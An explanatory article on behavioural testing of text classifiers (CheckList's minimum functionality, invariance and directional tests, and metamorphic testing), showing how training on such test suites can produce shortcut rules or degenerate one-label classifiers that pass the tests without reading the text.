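# Shortcut and degenerate solutions in behavioural testing of text classifiers

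## Text classifiers, behavioural tests and training on them

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a review. Developers usually measure its quality as the share of correct answers on labelled examples that it did not see in training. Behavioural tests supplement that figure by checking how the classifier responds to chosen inputs, such as a sentence with a negation, or to chosen changes in the input, such as a different place name. Many of these tests only compare the classifier's outputs with one another, which saves the work of labelling the correct answers. However, a classifier that gives every text the same label is perfectly consistent and can pass such tests, and training on them can even produce such a classifier.

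A modern classifier computes a probability for each label. For "I loved the food", a sentiment classifier might return 0.96 for positive and 0.04 for negative. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. Two texts can get the same prediction with different confidence. Large language models can also be prompted to classify text. Matton, Picard and colleagues instructed theirs to answer with the letter A or B in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026). They then converted the model's raw scores for the two letters into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum.

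Most text classifiers begin as a pre-trained language model, which has already been trained on a large body of text without task labels. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task. For each batch, it computes a loss, which is small when the model gives the correct labels high probability, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower that loss. Researchers turned BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, into a sentiment classifier by fine-tuning it on SST-2, which contains about 67,000 labelled sentences and phrases from film reviews.

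SST-2 is ordinary data for this task, meaning labelled examples from the same distribution as the main training set. The research papers call it i.i.d. data, for "independent and identically distributed". Developers train on one part of such data and report accuracy on a part that they held out. This accuracy estimates only how often the classifier is right on more text of the same kind. If an irrelevant word happens to appear more often in negative reviews, it does so in both parts, so relying on that word doesn't lower the classifier's held-out accuracy.

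An average can also hide a failure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that a fine-tuned BERT was right on 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, about the same as its accuracy overall. The same model failed 84.8% of their simple test sentences of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The change of subject from SST-2's film reviews to airlines might explain some of that gap, but it can't explain all of it, since RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with the same fine-tuning data, failed only 7.2% of the same test sentences.

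### CheckList and its three test types

Those test sentences belong to CheckList, the method and software tool that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. CheckList borrows from black-box testing in software engineering, where testers feed a program inputs and check the outputs without looking at the code. The user draws up a grid and tries to fill its cells with tests. The rows are linguistic capabilities, such as negation, vocabulary or robustness to typing errors, and the columns are three types of test. The paper illustrates the grid with a commercial sentiment service, Google Cloud's Natural Language.

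A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a simple input with a correct label that the model must give. One set of negation tests combines short lists of negations, positive verbs and nouns into sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which should all be classified as negative. Google's service failed on 76.4% of them.

An invariance test (INV) consists of an input and a changed version that must receive the same prediction. For example, one test takes a tweet in which a customer hopes an airline will be the first to fly to Cuba, and replaces Cuba with Canada. Nobody has to label the tweet positive or negative, because the country should make no difference to the prediction. Changing the location altered the service's prediction in 20.8% of cases, even though the researchers ignored probability changes of 0.1 or less.

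A directional test (DIR) also pairs an input with a changed version, but the prediction must, or must not, move in a stated direction. The researchers appended phrases like "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and required that the sentiment not become more positive, again with a margin of 0.1. The service failed 34.6% of the time. Some directional tests also require a particular label. For example, a model that detects duplicate questions must predict "not duplicate" when England is replaced with Turkey in one of two questions about England's population.

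Ribeiro and colleagues queried the commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020, so these failure rates don't describe what Google sells now, though the three test types are still in use.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, state the pass conditions formally. Write ŷ₀ for the list of label probabilities that the model returns for the original input, and ŷᵢ for the list it returns for the i-th changed version. Then:

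- An MFT passes if the most probable label in ŷ₀ equals the correct label y.
- An INV passes if the most probable label in ŷ₀ is also the most probable label in every ŷᵢ.
- A DIR passes if a comparison δ(ŷ₀, ŷᵢ) holds for every i. For the expectation "not more confident", δ holds when ŷᵢ[c*] ≤ ŷ₀[c*], where c* is the label that the model predicted for the original.

The correct label y is part of the first condition only, unless a directional test builds a required label into δ. This is the practical attraction of invariance and directional tests: a developer can generate them from any pile of unlabelled text. (These versions have no 0.1 margin, incidentally, so pass rates from the two papers are not directly comparable.)

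A test suite collects many such tests for one task. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe it as a hierarchy, following HateCheck, a suite for hate speech detection. The top level consists of functionality classes, such as negation, which correspond roughly to CheckList's capabilities. Each class contains functionalities, which are the specific behaviours under test, such as classifying a negated positive statement as negative. Each functionality contains test cases, such as "The movie was not good" with the label negative. A functionality's pass rate is the share of its test cases on which the model behaves as expected.

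The two researchers score a whole suite by taking the unweighted average of these pass rates. A functionality with a handful of cases therefore counts as much as one with thousands, which matters because some test types are much more common than others. In the CheckList suite for sentiment, they counted about 68,000 MFTs, 9,000 DIRs and 8,000 INVs.

### From diagnosis to training target

The Microsoft team behind one of the sentiment services had for years fixed bugs that staff or customers found and added new examples to its in-house benchmarks. When the team spent about five hours with CheckList, it still found many bugs it had not known about, and it planned to fix them in the next version of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues do not prescribe a way to fix such bugs in a neural network, which has no faulty line of code to correct.

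The obvious way to fix the failures is to train the model further on similar data, which the test suite already supplies. An MFT has the same form as an ordinary training example, an input with a label, and templates can produce thousands of them. For invariance and directional tests, developers can write a loss that is high when the two outputs violate the expectation. Suite training, which the papers call behavioural learning, is fine-tuning on cases from a test suite. Developers usually fine-tune the language model on ordinary data first and then on the suite.

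Training a classifier on a behavioural test suite improves its performance on the kinds of case it trained on, but makes its pass rate harder to interpret. Before this training, a good result on a few hundred sentences about food and flights was evidence that the model could handle negation, because nothing had prepared it for those sentences in particular. Afterwards, the model may pass because it handles negation or because it has learned some regularity of the templates. Holding out part of the suite for testing does not settle which, because the held-out cases come from the same templates. The suite then has the weakness of held-out accuracy that it was meant to compensate for.

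A test suite also cannot cover everything. The CheckList suite for sentiment tests whether changing a person's name alters the prediction, but Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that it has no such test for organisation names. A model could learn to ignore people's names, still react to organisation names, and have a perfect pass rate.

They describe a dilemma in which developers either ignore the feedback from a suite and give up a chance to improve the model, or train on it and risk overfitting to whatever the suite happens to cover. They tried to measure that risk in their own study, and in 2023 they did not recommend training on behavioural tests with the methods then available.

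### Shortcuts and degenerate solutions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of what can go wrong. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

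They place shortcuts within nested sets of rules. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also succeed on new data from the same distribution. This last group contains both the intended rule and the shortcuts, so no test on data from that distribution can separate them. In their toy experiment, a network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It scored well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, they found that it had learned position.

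When a test suite is also used for training, the definition of a shortcut must be extended to any decision rule that works on the tests or the training data but not on the task in general. For example, every sentence that the negation template generates is negative, so the rule "a negation word means negative" passes every case from that template, including cases the model has never seen. But the same rule gets "The food is not poor" wrong.

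A regularity in the training data does not prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, where the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. In the training data, negation words in the second sentence are associated with the label "contradiction". Edits that removed these words while preserving the relation between the sentences lowered the models' probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 percentage points on average, so the models relied on them. BERT also relied on three rarer patterns, but RoBERTa did not, although both had learned from the same data.

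Larger and newer models also learn shortcuts. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. To create a shortcut, they ended 95% of the wrong solutions in the training data, and only 5% of the right ones, with the remark "I think this solution is incorrect". They then measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.961 when the test data had the same pattern and 0.062 when the pattern was reversed.

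The difficulty of the mathematics does not fully explain this result, although even models trained without the planted pattern scored only about 0.7. The team repeated the experiment with an easier task, telling attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with the person's gender as the planted shortcut. Models trained on balanced data scored about 0.94, but with the shortcut in training, the score fell from 0.988 to 0.271 on reversed data. These models mostly went by gender, even though they could have used the job descriptions.

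A shortcut of this sort still depends on something in the text, whereas a degenerate solution satisfies the tests or the training loss while largely ignoring what the input says. Luz de Araujo and Roth saw this in reading comprehension, where some models trained on a test suite answered invariance tests with the first word of the passage or a full stop. A typing error in the question doesn't change such an answer, so the model passes the test.

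The typical degenerate solution in classification is a one-label classifier, which predicts the same label for every input, though its confidence may vary. The same two researchers found that a sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests came close to this. The extreme case is a constant-output classifier, which also returns the same probabilities for every input. The table shows the difference using invented probabilities for the label "negative".

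| Text and correct answer | Intended rule | Shortcut ("negation word means negative") | One-label classifier | Constant-output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved the food." (positive) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| "I didn't love the food." (negative) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| "The food is not poor." (not negative) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Real models can also lean strongly towards one label without becoming one-label classifiers. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports on a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was option C 75% of the time. About 70% of its wrong answers were then C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original questions.

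The classifiers in the last two columns of the table both label all three sentences negative, so they seem equally useless for finding out whether the food was good. A directional test can still distinguish them, because it may compare probabilities, while an invariance test compares only predictions. The one-label classifier can fail a directional test if its confidence moves the wrong way, which can't happen with the constant-output classifier because its confidence never changes.

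## Which tests a one-label classifier passes

The pass condition determines whether a classifier can pass a test without using the text. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe every test case as a list of inputs with an expectation function, b, which takes the model's predictions for all the inputs and returns 1 if the model behaved as expected and 0 otherwise.

The function b doesn't receive the texts, so it can only compare the predictions with each other unless the test's author has written the correct answer into it.

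Suppose that a classifier returns the same list of probabilities, q, for every text. Then ŷ₀ and every ŷᵢ are equal to q, and the pass conditions reduce to these:

- MFT: b = 1 if the most probable label in q is the correct label y.
- INV: b = 1 if the most probable label in q is the same as the most probable label in q, which is always true.
- DIR: b = 1 if δ(q, q) holds.

A relation is reflexive if everything has that relation to itself. "Has the same label as" and "is at most" are reflexive, while "is less than" is not. A classifier that always gives the same output passes every test that requires only a reflexive relation between outputs. This is true whatever the texts, the language or the number of labels, so the classifier would also pass any further tests of this kind, however subtle.

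A constant-output classifier would have passed every case in the five invariance tests for sentiment that Ribeiro and colleagues reported, but the three commercial services and two research models they tested each failed at least 2.4% of the cases in every test. The researchers had selected these five tests for their high failure rates. Amazon's service failed 24.8% of the cases in which they added random web addresses and user names to tweets.

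### The directional conditions for sentiment

Luz de Araujo and Roth use four versions of the comparison δ for sentiment. In the table, c* is again the label the model predicted for the original text.

| Expectation | Example of a change | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Not more negative | Add a positive phrase | ŷᵢ[negative] ≤ ŷ₀[negative] |
| Not more positive | Add a negative phrase | ŷᵢ[positive] ≤ ŷ₀[positive] |
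| Not more confident | Add "somewhat" or "I used to think" | ŷᵢ[c*] ≤ ŷ₀[c*] |
| Not less confident | Add "really" or "very" | ŷᵢ[c*] ≥ ŷ₀[c*] |

All four conditions use "at most" or "at least", so an unchanged probability passes. For example, a classifier that gives every text a 0.90 probability of being negative passes the first test when someone adds "You are extraordinary." to a tweet about an airline, because the probability stays at 0.90.

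Replacing "at most" with "less than" would catch this classifier, but good classifiers would fail the new test too. The two researchers' BERT model, trained only on ordinary data, had an average confidence of 0.97 on the suite. Adding "really" can't make a model more certain if it is already certain, so such a model would fail a test that required an increase. For the same reason, it can't fail a test that requires it to be "not more confident", so we learn very little from its pass.

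Luz de Araujo and Roth also object that these tests treat confidence as a measure of how strong the sentiment is. A model's confidence may be low because a sentence is difficult or ambiguous, rather than because its sentiment is mild. If so, even a correct classifier need not be more confident about "I really liked it" than about "I liked it", and a strict test would be wrong to require higher confidence.

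### Tests that demand a label or a change

The directional tests for question pairs, however, require a particular label, as in the example of England and Turkey. Luz de Araujo and Roth's δ compares the prediction for the changed pair with the required label and ignores the prediction for the original, so these tests are in effect MFTs.

A classifier that always answers "not duplicate" passes every test that requires that label. But CheckList also includes a directional test that paraphrases one question of a pair and requires the answer "duplicate", and the classifier fails every case in that test.

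Both one-label classifiers pass one of CheckList's tests for question pairs, although BERT failed 9.7% of its cases. In this test, if a model predicts that question a is a duplicate of both b and c, it must also predict that b is a duplicate of c. A classifier that always answers "not duplicate" passes every case because it never predicts that a is a duplicate of b or c. One that always answers "duplicate" passes every case because it always predicts that b is a duplicate of c.

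A constant-output classifier fails every test that requires the output to change. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations between inputs and outputs that researchers had used to test language software. The most common requirement is that the output stay equivalent, which a constant-output classifier always meets. The second most common is that the output differ, for instance after someone adds a negation. Another relation requires the sentiment to become more positive after someone adds positive text, whereas CheckList requires only that it not become more negative.

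### Varying confidence, swapped labels and tolerance

A one-label classifier whose confidence varies passes every invariance test (INV) because its predicted label never changes. It can fail a directional expectation test (DIR), for example if its probability for "negative" rises from 0.71 to 0.80 when a tester adds a compliment to a review.

How often this happens depends on what drives the confidence. If changes in confidence are unrelated to the meaning of the edit, a case with n changed versions has a 1/(n + 1) chance of passing, which is one half when there is only one changed version. The original must have the highest of the n + 1 probabilities (or the lowest, depending on the condition), and each version is equally likely to have it.

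A classifier can also get every label wrong and still pass every INV. One example is a perfect sentiment classifier with its two labels swapped, so that it reports the probability of "positive" as the probability of "negative" and vice versa. Its INV results don't change, because two texts that had the same label before the swap still share a label after it. It fails "not more negative" whenever a compliment makes the perfect classifier's output more positive, but it passes the two confidence conditions. Those concern whichever label the model predicted for the original text, and the swap renames that label without changing its probability. The swapped classifier also passes tests that merely require a different label, although those tests can catch a one-label classifier.

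CheckList's own INVs for sentiment, and its DIRs that add a phrase, allow a margin of 0.1, which makes them easier to pass than Luz de Araujo and Roth's versions. A classifier whose probabilities for "negative" vary, but always lie between 0.85 and 0.95, passes all of these tests because no two of its probabilities differ by more than 0.1.

The same is true of a two-label classifier whose probabilities all lie between 0.46 and 0.54, even though its label may change constantly. The margin is sensible for a working model, since tiny fluctuations don't matter much, but it lets more uninformative classifiers pass.

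### How much this adds to a score

Suppose a sentiment suite has 40 INVs, 30 DIRs and 30 MFTs, with 13 of the MFTs labelled negative and 17 labelled positive. A classifier that always predicts negative with constant probabilities passes all 40 INVs, all 30 DIRs and 13 MFTs, or 83 of the 100 cases.

The table compares the one-label classifier with three other invented classifiers. The comparison assumes that every INV and DIR has one changed version, and that half the DIRs concern sentiment and half concern confidence. It also assumes that a perfect classifier's sentiment probabilities move in the right direction in every sentiment DIR.

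| Classifier | INVs passed (of 40) | DIRs passed (of 30) | MFTs passed (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative, constant probabilities | 40 | 30 | 13 | 83 |
| Always negative, confidence moves at random | 40 | about 15 | 13 | about 68 |
| Perfect classifier with its labels swapped | 40 | 15 | 0 | 55 |
| Working classifier with some faults | 32 | 24 | 27 | 83 |

The first and last classifiers have the same total, although one is right on 90% of the MFTs and the other on 43%. A real classifier that favours one label, but doesn't always predict it, would get some of the same undeserved passes.

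The size of the problem depends on the mix of tests. Let m be the share of MFTs in the suite and p the share of MFTs whose correct label is the one that the classifier always gives. Its pass rate is then

1 − m(1 − p).

With m = 0.3 and p = 13/30, this gives 0.83. In the actual CheckList suite for sentiment, about 80% of the cases are MFTs, and Luz de Araujo and Roth put the negative share of those at about 43%, so the same classifier would pass only about 55% of all cases. Their own score averages over functionalities, so it depends instead on how many functionalities consist of MFTs.

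### Metamorphic testing and its blind spot

Ribeiro and colleagues modelled invariance and directional tests on metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), partly for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, a tester can't easily tell whether the reported distance is the shortest.

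The tester knows how certain distances must relate to each other. If every link works in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. And if v is a point on the shortest path from x to y, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the distance from x to y. If the program's answers violate such a metamorphic relation, it has a bug. But a program that reports a distance of 0 for every pair of points satisfies both relations.

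Chen and colleagues intended these relations to supplement other ways of choosing tests. They start from a test that has not revealed an error, and in several of their examples they first check the output directly. For instance, if a program returns the position of an entry in a sorted list, they check that the entry is there. This would quickly expose a program that always returned the same position. CheckList's invariance tests on unlabelled tweets have no such check, because nobody has established the correct sentiment of the original tweet.

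Later papers state this limitation in their definitions. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) defines a metamorphic relation as one that must hold if the program is correct on the inputs in question. A violation therefore proves that something is wrong, but the relation may also hold when the program is incorrect. *GenMorph* (2023), a paper on generating such relations automatically, calls an incorrect execution that passes a "false negative".

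Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, illustrate metamorphic testing with the sine function, whose value must stay the same when 2π is added to the input. Cosine and every constant function also satisfy this relation.

Their experiment gives an idea of how often wrong programs get through. They used genetic programming, which evolves programs through random variation and selection, and based the selection on both labelled examples and metamorphic tests. In one task, the program had to convert an exam score into a grade. The metamorphic tests required a higher score to give an equal or better grade and a lower score an equal or worse one, so a program that gives everyone an A passes them all. With 25 labelled examples and 175 metamorphic tests, 74% of the runs found a program that passed all 200. Only 14% found one that also succeeded on the separate test set of 1,000 labelled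 cases.

Still, the relations helped. With the 25 labelled examples alone, 83% of the runs produced a program that fitted them, but just 4% succeeded on the test set.

A relation that rules out constants does not guarantee better programs either. In another task, counting the odd numbers in a list, one relation required the count to rise when the tester added odd numbers. Sobania and colleagues measured a success rate on the test set of 20% with the metamorphic tests and 28% without them, again with 25 labelled examples.

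Cho and colleagues measured the blind spot in language models. They ran about 560,000 tests, based on 36 relations, on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. Their data had correct labels, so they could check whether the answer to each original input was right:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

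By these figures, the relations missed roughly 73% of the wrong answers (27 out of 37). The true share may be lower, because one of the four tasks, relation extraction, often has several valid answers, and comparing them with a single label counted some as wrong. But the share for sentiment alone is similar, at about 72%, since the relation held despite a wrong answer in 13% of the tests and caught the wrong answer in 5%.

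These models did not give every text the same label. The researchers' explanation is that a model that gets the original wrong often gets the changed version wrong in a similar way. A weak relation makes wrong answers even harder to detect. In natural language inference, two relations required only that the model not answer "contradiction" for a certain pair of sentences. The models almost never violated them in about 3,000 tests each, yet about 27% of the original answers were wrong. All three models are old, so their error rates are out of date, but the explanation doesn't depend on anything particular to them.

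*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy and relation tests side by side for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One task was to classify 50 chat messages as positive, negative or neutral. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o was 90 to 94% accurate, depending on the type of change, and passed 84 to 88% of the relation tests. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would have passed every test that required the output to stay the same, but it would have been right on only about a third of the messages, because the three labels were balanced.

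Their negation relation formally requires a reversed output, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would fail it. However, their examples keep the meaning. In them, "I'm so tired" becomes "I'm so not energetic", and "common" becomes "not uncommon". The correct output therefore stays the same, and a test that accepted it would also accept a constant answer.

### The faults that these tests do find

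Developers mostly run these tests on classifiers that do respond to the text, and the tests find real faults in them. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" when Racharak and colleagues asked whether the United States Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis. When they misspelled the disease as "scleorsis", it answered "no". At least one of these answers is wrong, whatever the Academy's admission rules are.

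Cho and colleagues found violations in 18% of their tests. In about 11% of all tests, the model answered the original correctly but still violated the relation, so a labelled test of the original alone would have passed. When the researchers ran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times, 62% of them failed in at least six of the ten runs.

With natural language, though, a violation does not prove an error as firmly as it does with distances in a network. The researchers inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the text too much or too little. In one case, a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which could reasonably change a model's answer.

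Even so, 62% is a good yield for a method that needs no labels. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool behind Cho and colleagues' study, presents the lack of labels as the difference between the tool and traditional testing. The researchers suggest using violations to choose which inputs people should label, so that they spend their effort where a fault is likely.

They also suggest running the tests automatically after every change to a model or its prompt and checking whether the failure rate has risen significantly. This would detect many kinds of damage. But if the tests only required the output to stay the same, a change that turned the model into a one-label classifier would reduce the failure rate to zero.

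## Why training on these tests can end in one label

Pass or fail results are of no use as a training signal, because fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and a tiny change in a weight hardly ever turns a fail into a pass. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore replaced the pass conditions with losses that vary smoothly with the model's probabilities. For sentiment, their losses for invariance and directional tests, like the tests themselves, contain no correct label, so a classifier that ignores the text can minimise both.

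### The invariance loss

For minimum functionality tests (MFTs), the two researchers use cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. When one label is correct, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. All the figures below use natural logarithms, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303.

Their loss for invariance tests (INVs) is also a cross-entropy, but the model's own prediction for the original text takes the place of the correct label:

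ℓ(ŷ₀, ŷᵢ) = −Σₖ ŷ₀[k] · log ŷᵢ[k]

The sum runs over the labels k, and ŷᵢ is the prediction for one randomly chosen changed version of the text. The target ŷ₀ comes from the model, so unlike an annotator's label, it changes with the model's weights. Training can therefore lower this loss by changing ŷ₀.

Since log ŷᵢ[k] equals log ŷ₀[k] minus log(ŷ₀[k]/ŷᵢ[k]), the loss splits into two parts:

ℓ(ŷ₀, ŷᵢ) = −Σₖ ŷ₀[k] · log ŷ₀[k] + Σₖ ŷ₀[k] · log(ŷ₀[k]/ŷᵢ[k])

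The first part is the entropy of the original prediction, which measures how undecided it is. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is zero only when they are identical. Neither part can be negative, so the whole loss is zero only if the two predictions are the same and fully confident. (A softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so strictly speaking the loss can only come as close to zero as one likes.)

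The following table gives some values for two labels.

| Prediction for the original | Prediction for the changed version | Entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.127 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 1.758 | 2.083 |

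Luz de Araujo and Roth remark that this loss reaches its global minimum when the predictions are the same. That is right if ŷ₀ is fixed, because only the divergence can then change. If both predictions can change, agreement isn't enough to minimise the loss. Two predictions of 0.5 agree perfectly but give a loss of 0.693, while predictions of 0.99 and 0.9 disagree slightly and give a loss of only 0.127.

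The loss penalises failures of the invariance test, as intended. With two labels, any pair that gets different labels has a loss above 0.693, so any pair with a lower loss has passed. But the loss also falls when the model becomes more confident about a pair whose labels already agree, even though the test only requires the two labels to match.

### The directional loss

For directional tests (DIRs), the loss starts from the size of the violation, ε. If the expectation is "not more negative", then

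ε = max(0, ŷᵢ[negative] − ŷ₀[negative]),

which is the amount by which the probability of "negative" rose, or zero if it didn't rise. The other three sentiment conditions have error measures of the same form. The loss is

ℓ = −log(1 − ε).

If a compliment raises the probability of "negative" from 0.71 to 0.80, ε is 0.09 and the loss is 0.094. A rise of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693, and a rise of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.303.

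A constant-output classifier has ŷᵢ = ŷ₀ for every pair, so the difference is zero under all four conditions, and both ε and the directional loss are zero. This is true whatever the classifier's confidence. A classifier that returns (0.5, 0.5) for every text has no directional loss, although its loss on every invariance pair is 0.693.

The two researchers included the maximum in the formula to penalise only violations. A case that the model passes therefore adds nothing to the loss, however narrowly it passes. If someone adds "You are extraordinary." to an angry tweet and the prediction doesn't move, the loss is zero, just as it would be if the probability of "negative" had halved.

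None of this applies to the DIRs for question pairs, which require a particular label. The researchers trained on these with the ordinary labelled loss. If half the pairs in such a set are duplicates, a classifier that gives the same output for every pair has an average loss of at least 0.693, which it reaches by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each label.

### Different classifiers with the same loss

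A sentiment classifier that is always right, never reacts to irrelevant changes and is always fully confident has zero invariance loss. Its directional loss is also zero, since its probabilities either stay where they are or move with the sentiment. A classifier that labels every text negative with full confidence has zero loss on both as well. Both are global minima, so training on these two test types alone gives no reason to choose one over the other.

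There are many more such minima. If a classifier gives a tweet and all its changed versions the same label with full confidence, both losses are zero, whichever label it chooses for each tweet. With ten tweets and two labels, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to do this. Only one gets all ten original tweets right, and two use a single label throughout.

Reading comprehension, where the model picks a stretch of words from a passage as its answer, has the same problem. The model gives each word a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. Changing "Chicago" to "Los Angeles" shifts the later words by one position, so Luz de Araujo and Roth compared the outputs only for the words that both versions share. A model that puts all its probability on the same shared word in both versions has zero invariance loss, whatever the question. Some of their models answered with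 the first word of the passage, which can minimise the loss in this way.

The same ambiguity affects newer work on language models, such as *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which describes a way to train them without labelled data to give the same answer however a prompt is worded. It measures agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of a prompt get the same label. If eight of ten wordings get label A and two get label B, agreement is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9), or about 0.64. A model that is right under every wording scores 1, but so does a collapsed model, which gives every input the same label. *Flip-Flop Consistency* notes that high agreement may come from a collapsed model, and also reports a measure based on correct labels.

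### Why the directional tests added little

Luz de Araujo and Roth found that directional tests, which might have taught a model to pay attention to compliments and insults, provided hardly any training signal for sentiment because the loss was close to zero from the start. They attribute the low loss to the model's average confidence of 0.97.

In tests that require the model to be "not more confident", the largest possible violation is a rise from 0.97 to 1, which incurs a penalty of only about 0.03.

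The ceiling is only part of the explanation, since confidence of 0.97 can still fall a long way. A drop to 0.60 after the addition of "really" would violate "not less confident" and incur a penalty of 0.462. The shape of the softmax function probably makes such drops rare. With two labels, the probability depends only on the difference between the two raw scores. At a difference of 0, the probability is 0.50, and a shift of 0.5 in the difference raises it to 0.62. At a difference of 3.5, it is about 0.97, and a shift of 0.5 in the wrong direction lowers it only to 0.95. The same small shift therefore produces a much smaller violation when the model is confident.

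The two researchers suggest that confidence regularisation, which keeps a model's predictions from becoming too confident, could make these tests more useful. But it would work against the invariance loss, which falls as confidence rises.

Better-spread probabilities would not remove the objection that confidence differs from strength of sentiment. The researchers propose using the model's probabilities only for tests that concern confidence, and testing strength of sentiment only in tasks with numerical or finer-grained labels, such as one to five stars. The tester could then require a review's predicted rating to move from four stars to five, which is impossible for a model that always gives the same output.

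The sentiment DIRs don't counteract a model's drift towards one label, because their loss approaches zero as the model's outputs approach a constant.

### From an accurate model to one label

The formulas prove that a one-label classifier can be a global minimum, but not that training will reach it. In the standard procedure, the model has already learned the task from ordinary data, so the minimum where it classifies everything correctly might seem closer. Any explanation of why training can end at the one-label minimum instead is partly conjecture.

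Changing an accurate model can still reduce its loss. Suppose its confidence is always 0.97 and 5% of the invariance pairs get opposite labels. A pair that agrees has a loss of 0.135 and one that disagrees has a loss of 3.402, so the average is 0.298, and the few disagreements account for more than half of it. Training can remove them by making the model ignore irrelevant changes or by making it ignore the text entirely. If confidence stays at 0.97, the average loss falls to 0.135 either way.

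The second repair may be easier for a network to make. The last layer of a BERT classifier adds a constant, called a bias, to the raw score of each label. If the bias for "negative" is large enough, every text gets that label, whatever the rest of the network computes. The network would have to memorise an arbitrary pattern of labels over thousands of tweets. Training therefore plausibly ends near either the original classifier or a constant one, but this argument doesn't determine which.

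### Whether the target moves

The effect of the invariance loss depends largely on how the programmer implements it. The gradient can flow through both predictions, so each training step changes the original's prediction as well as the changed version's. Or the programmer can treat the original's prediction, ŷ₀, as a fixed target during the step, so that only the prediction for the changed version produces a gradient. The value of the loss is the same in both cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth don't specify in their article which version they used, though their public code would show it.

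The difference is easy to calculate for two labels. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of "negative" for the original and the changed version, and let z₀ and z₁ be the corresponding differences between the raw scores for "negative" and "positive". If the gradient flows through both, a training step pushes

- z₀ in proportion to p₀(1 − p₀) · z₁
- z₁ in proportion to p₀ − p₁.

If ŷ₀ is a fixed target, the first push disappears. The table shows both for three pairs, where a plus sign means towards "negative".

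| p₀ | p₁ | Push on the original | Push on the changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.10 | +0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.53 | +0.50 |

The predictions for the first pair already agree. Training on this pair doesn't change the model if the target is fixed, but if the gradient flows through both predictions, it further raises the predicted probability that the text is negative, whether or not it is.

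When the model makes confident but different predictions for a text and its changed version, training mostly moves the changed version's prediction toward the original's, as intended. But if the model is uncertain about the original and confident about the changed version, the original's prediction moves at least as much as the changed version's. A developer who adds a random web address to a tweet could then find that the model's mistake on the edited tweet now also appears on the original.

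These pushes apply to each text's scores separately. But a real training step changes weights that all texts share, so it also changes the prediction for the original text, even when the target is fixed.

### What studies of entropy suggest

If the gradient flows through both predictions, training on pairs that agree amounts to minimising the entropy of the model's predictions. Test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model on unlabelled data as they arrive, uses the same technique. Researchers have studied the technique's tendency to collapse models onto one label mainly in image models, so their results apply to text classifiers only by analogy.

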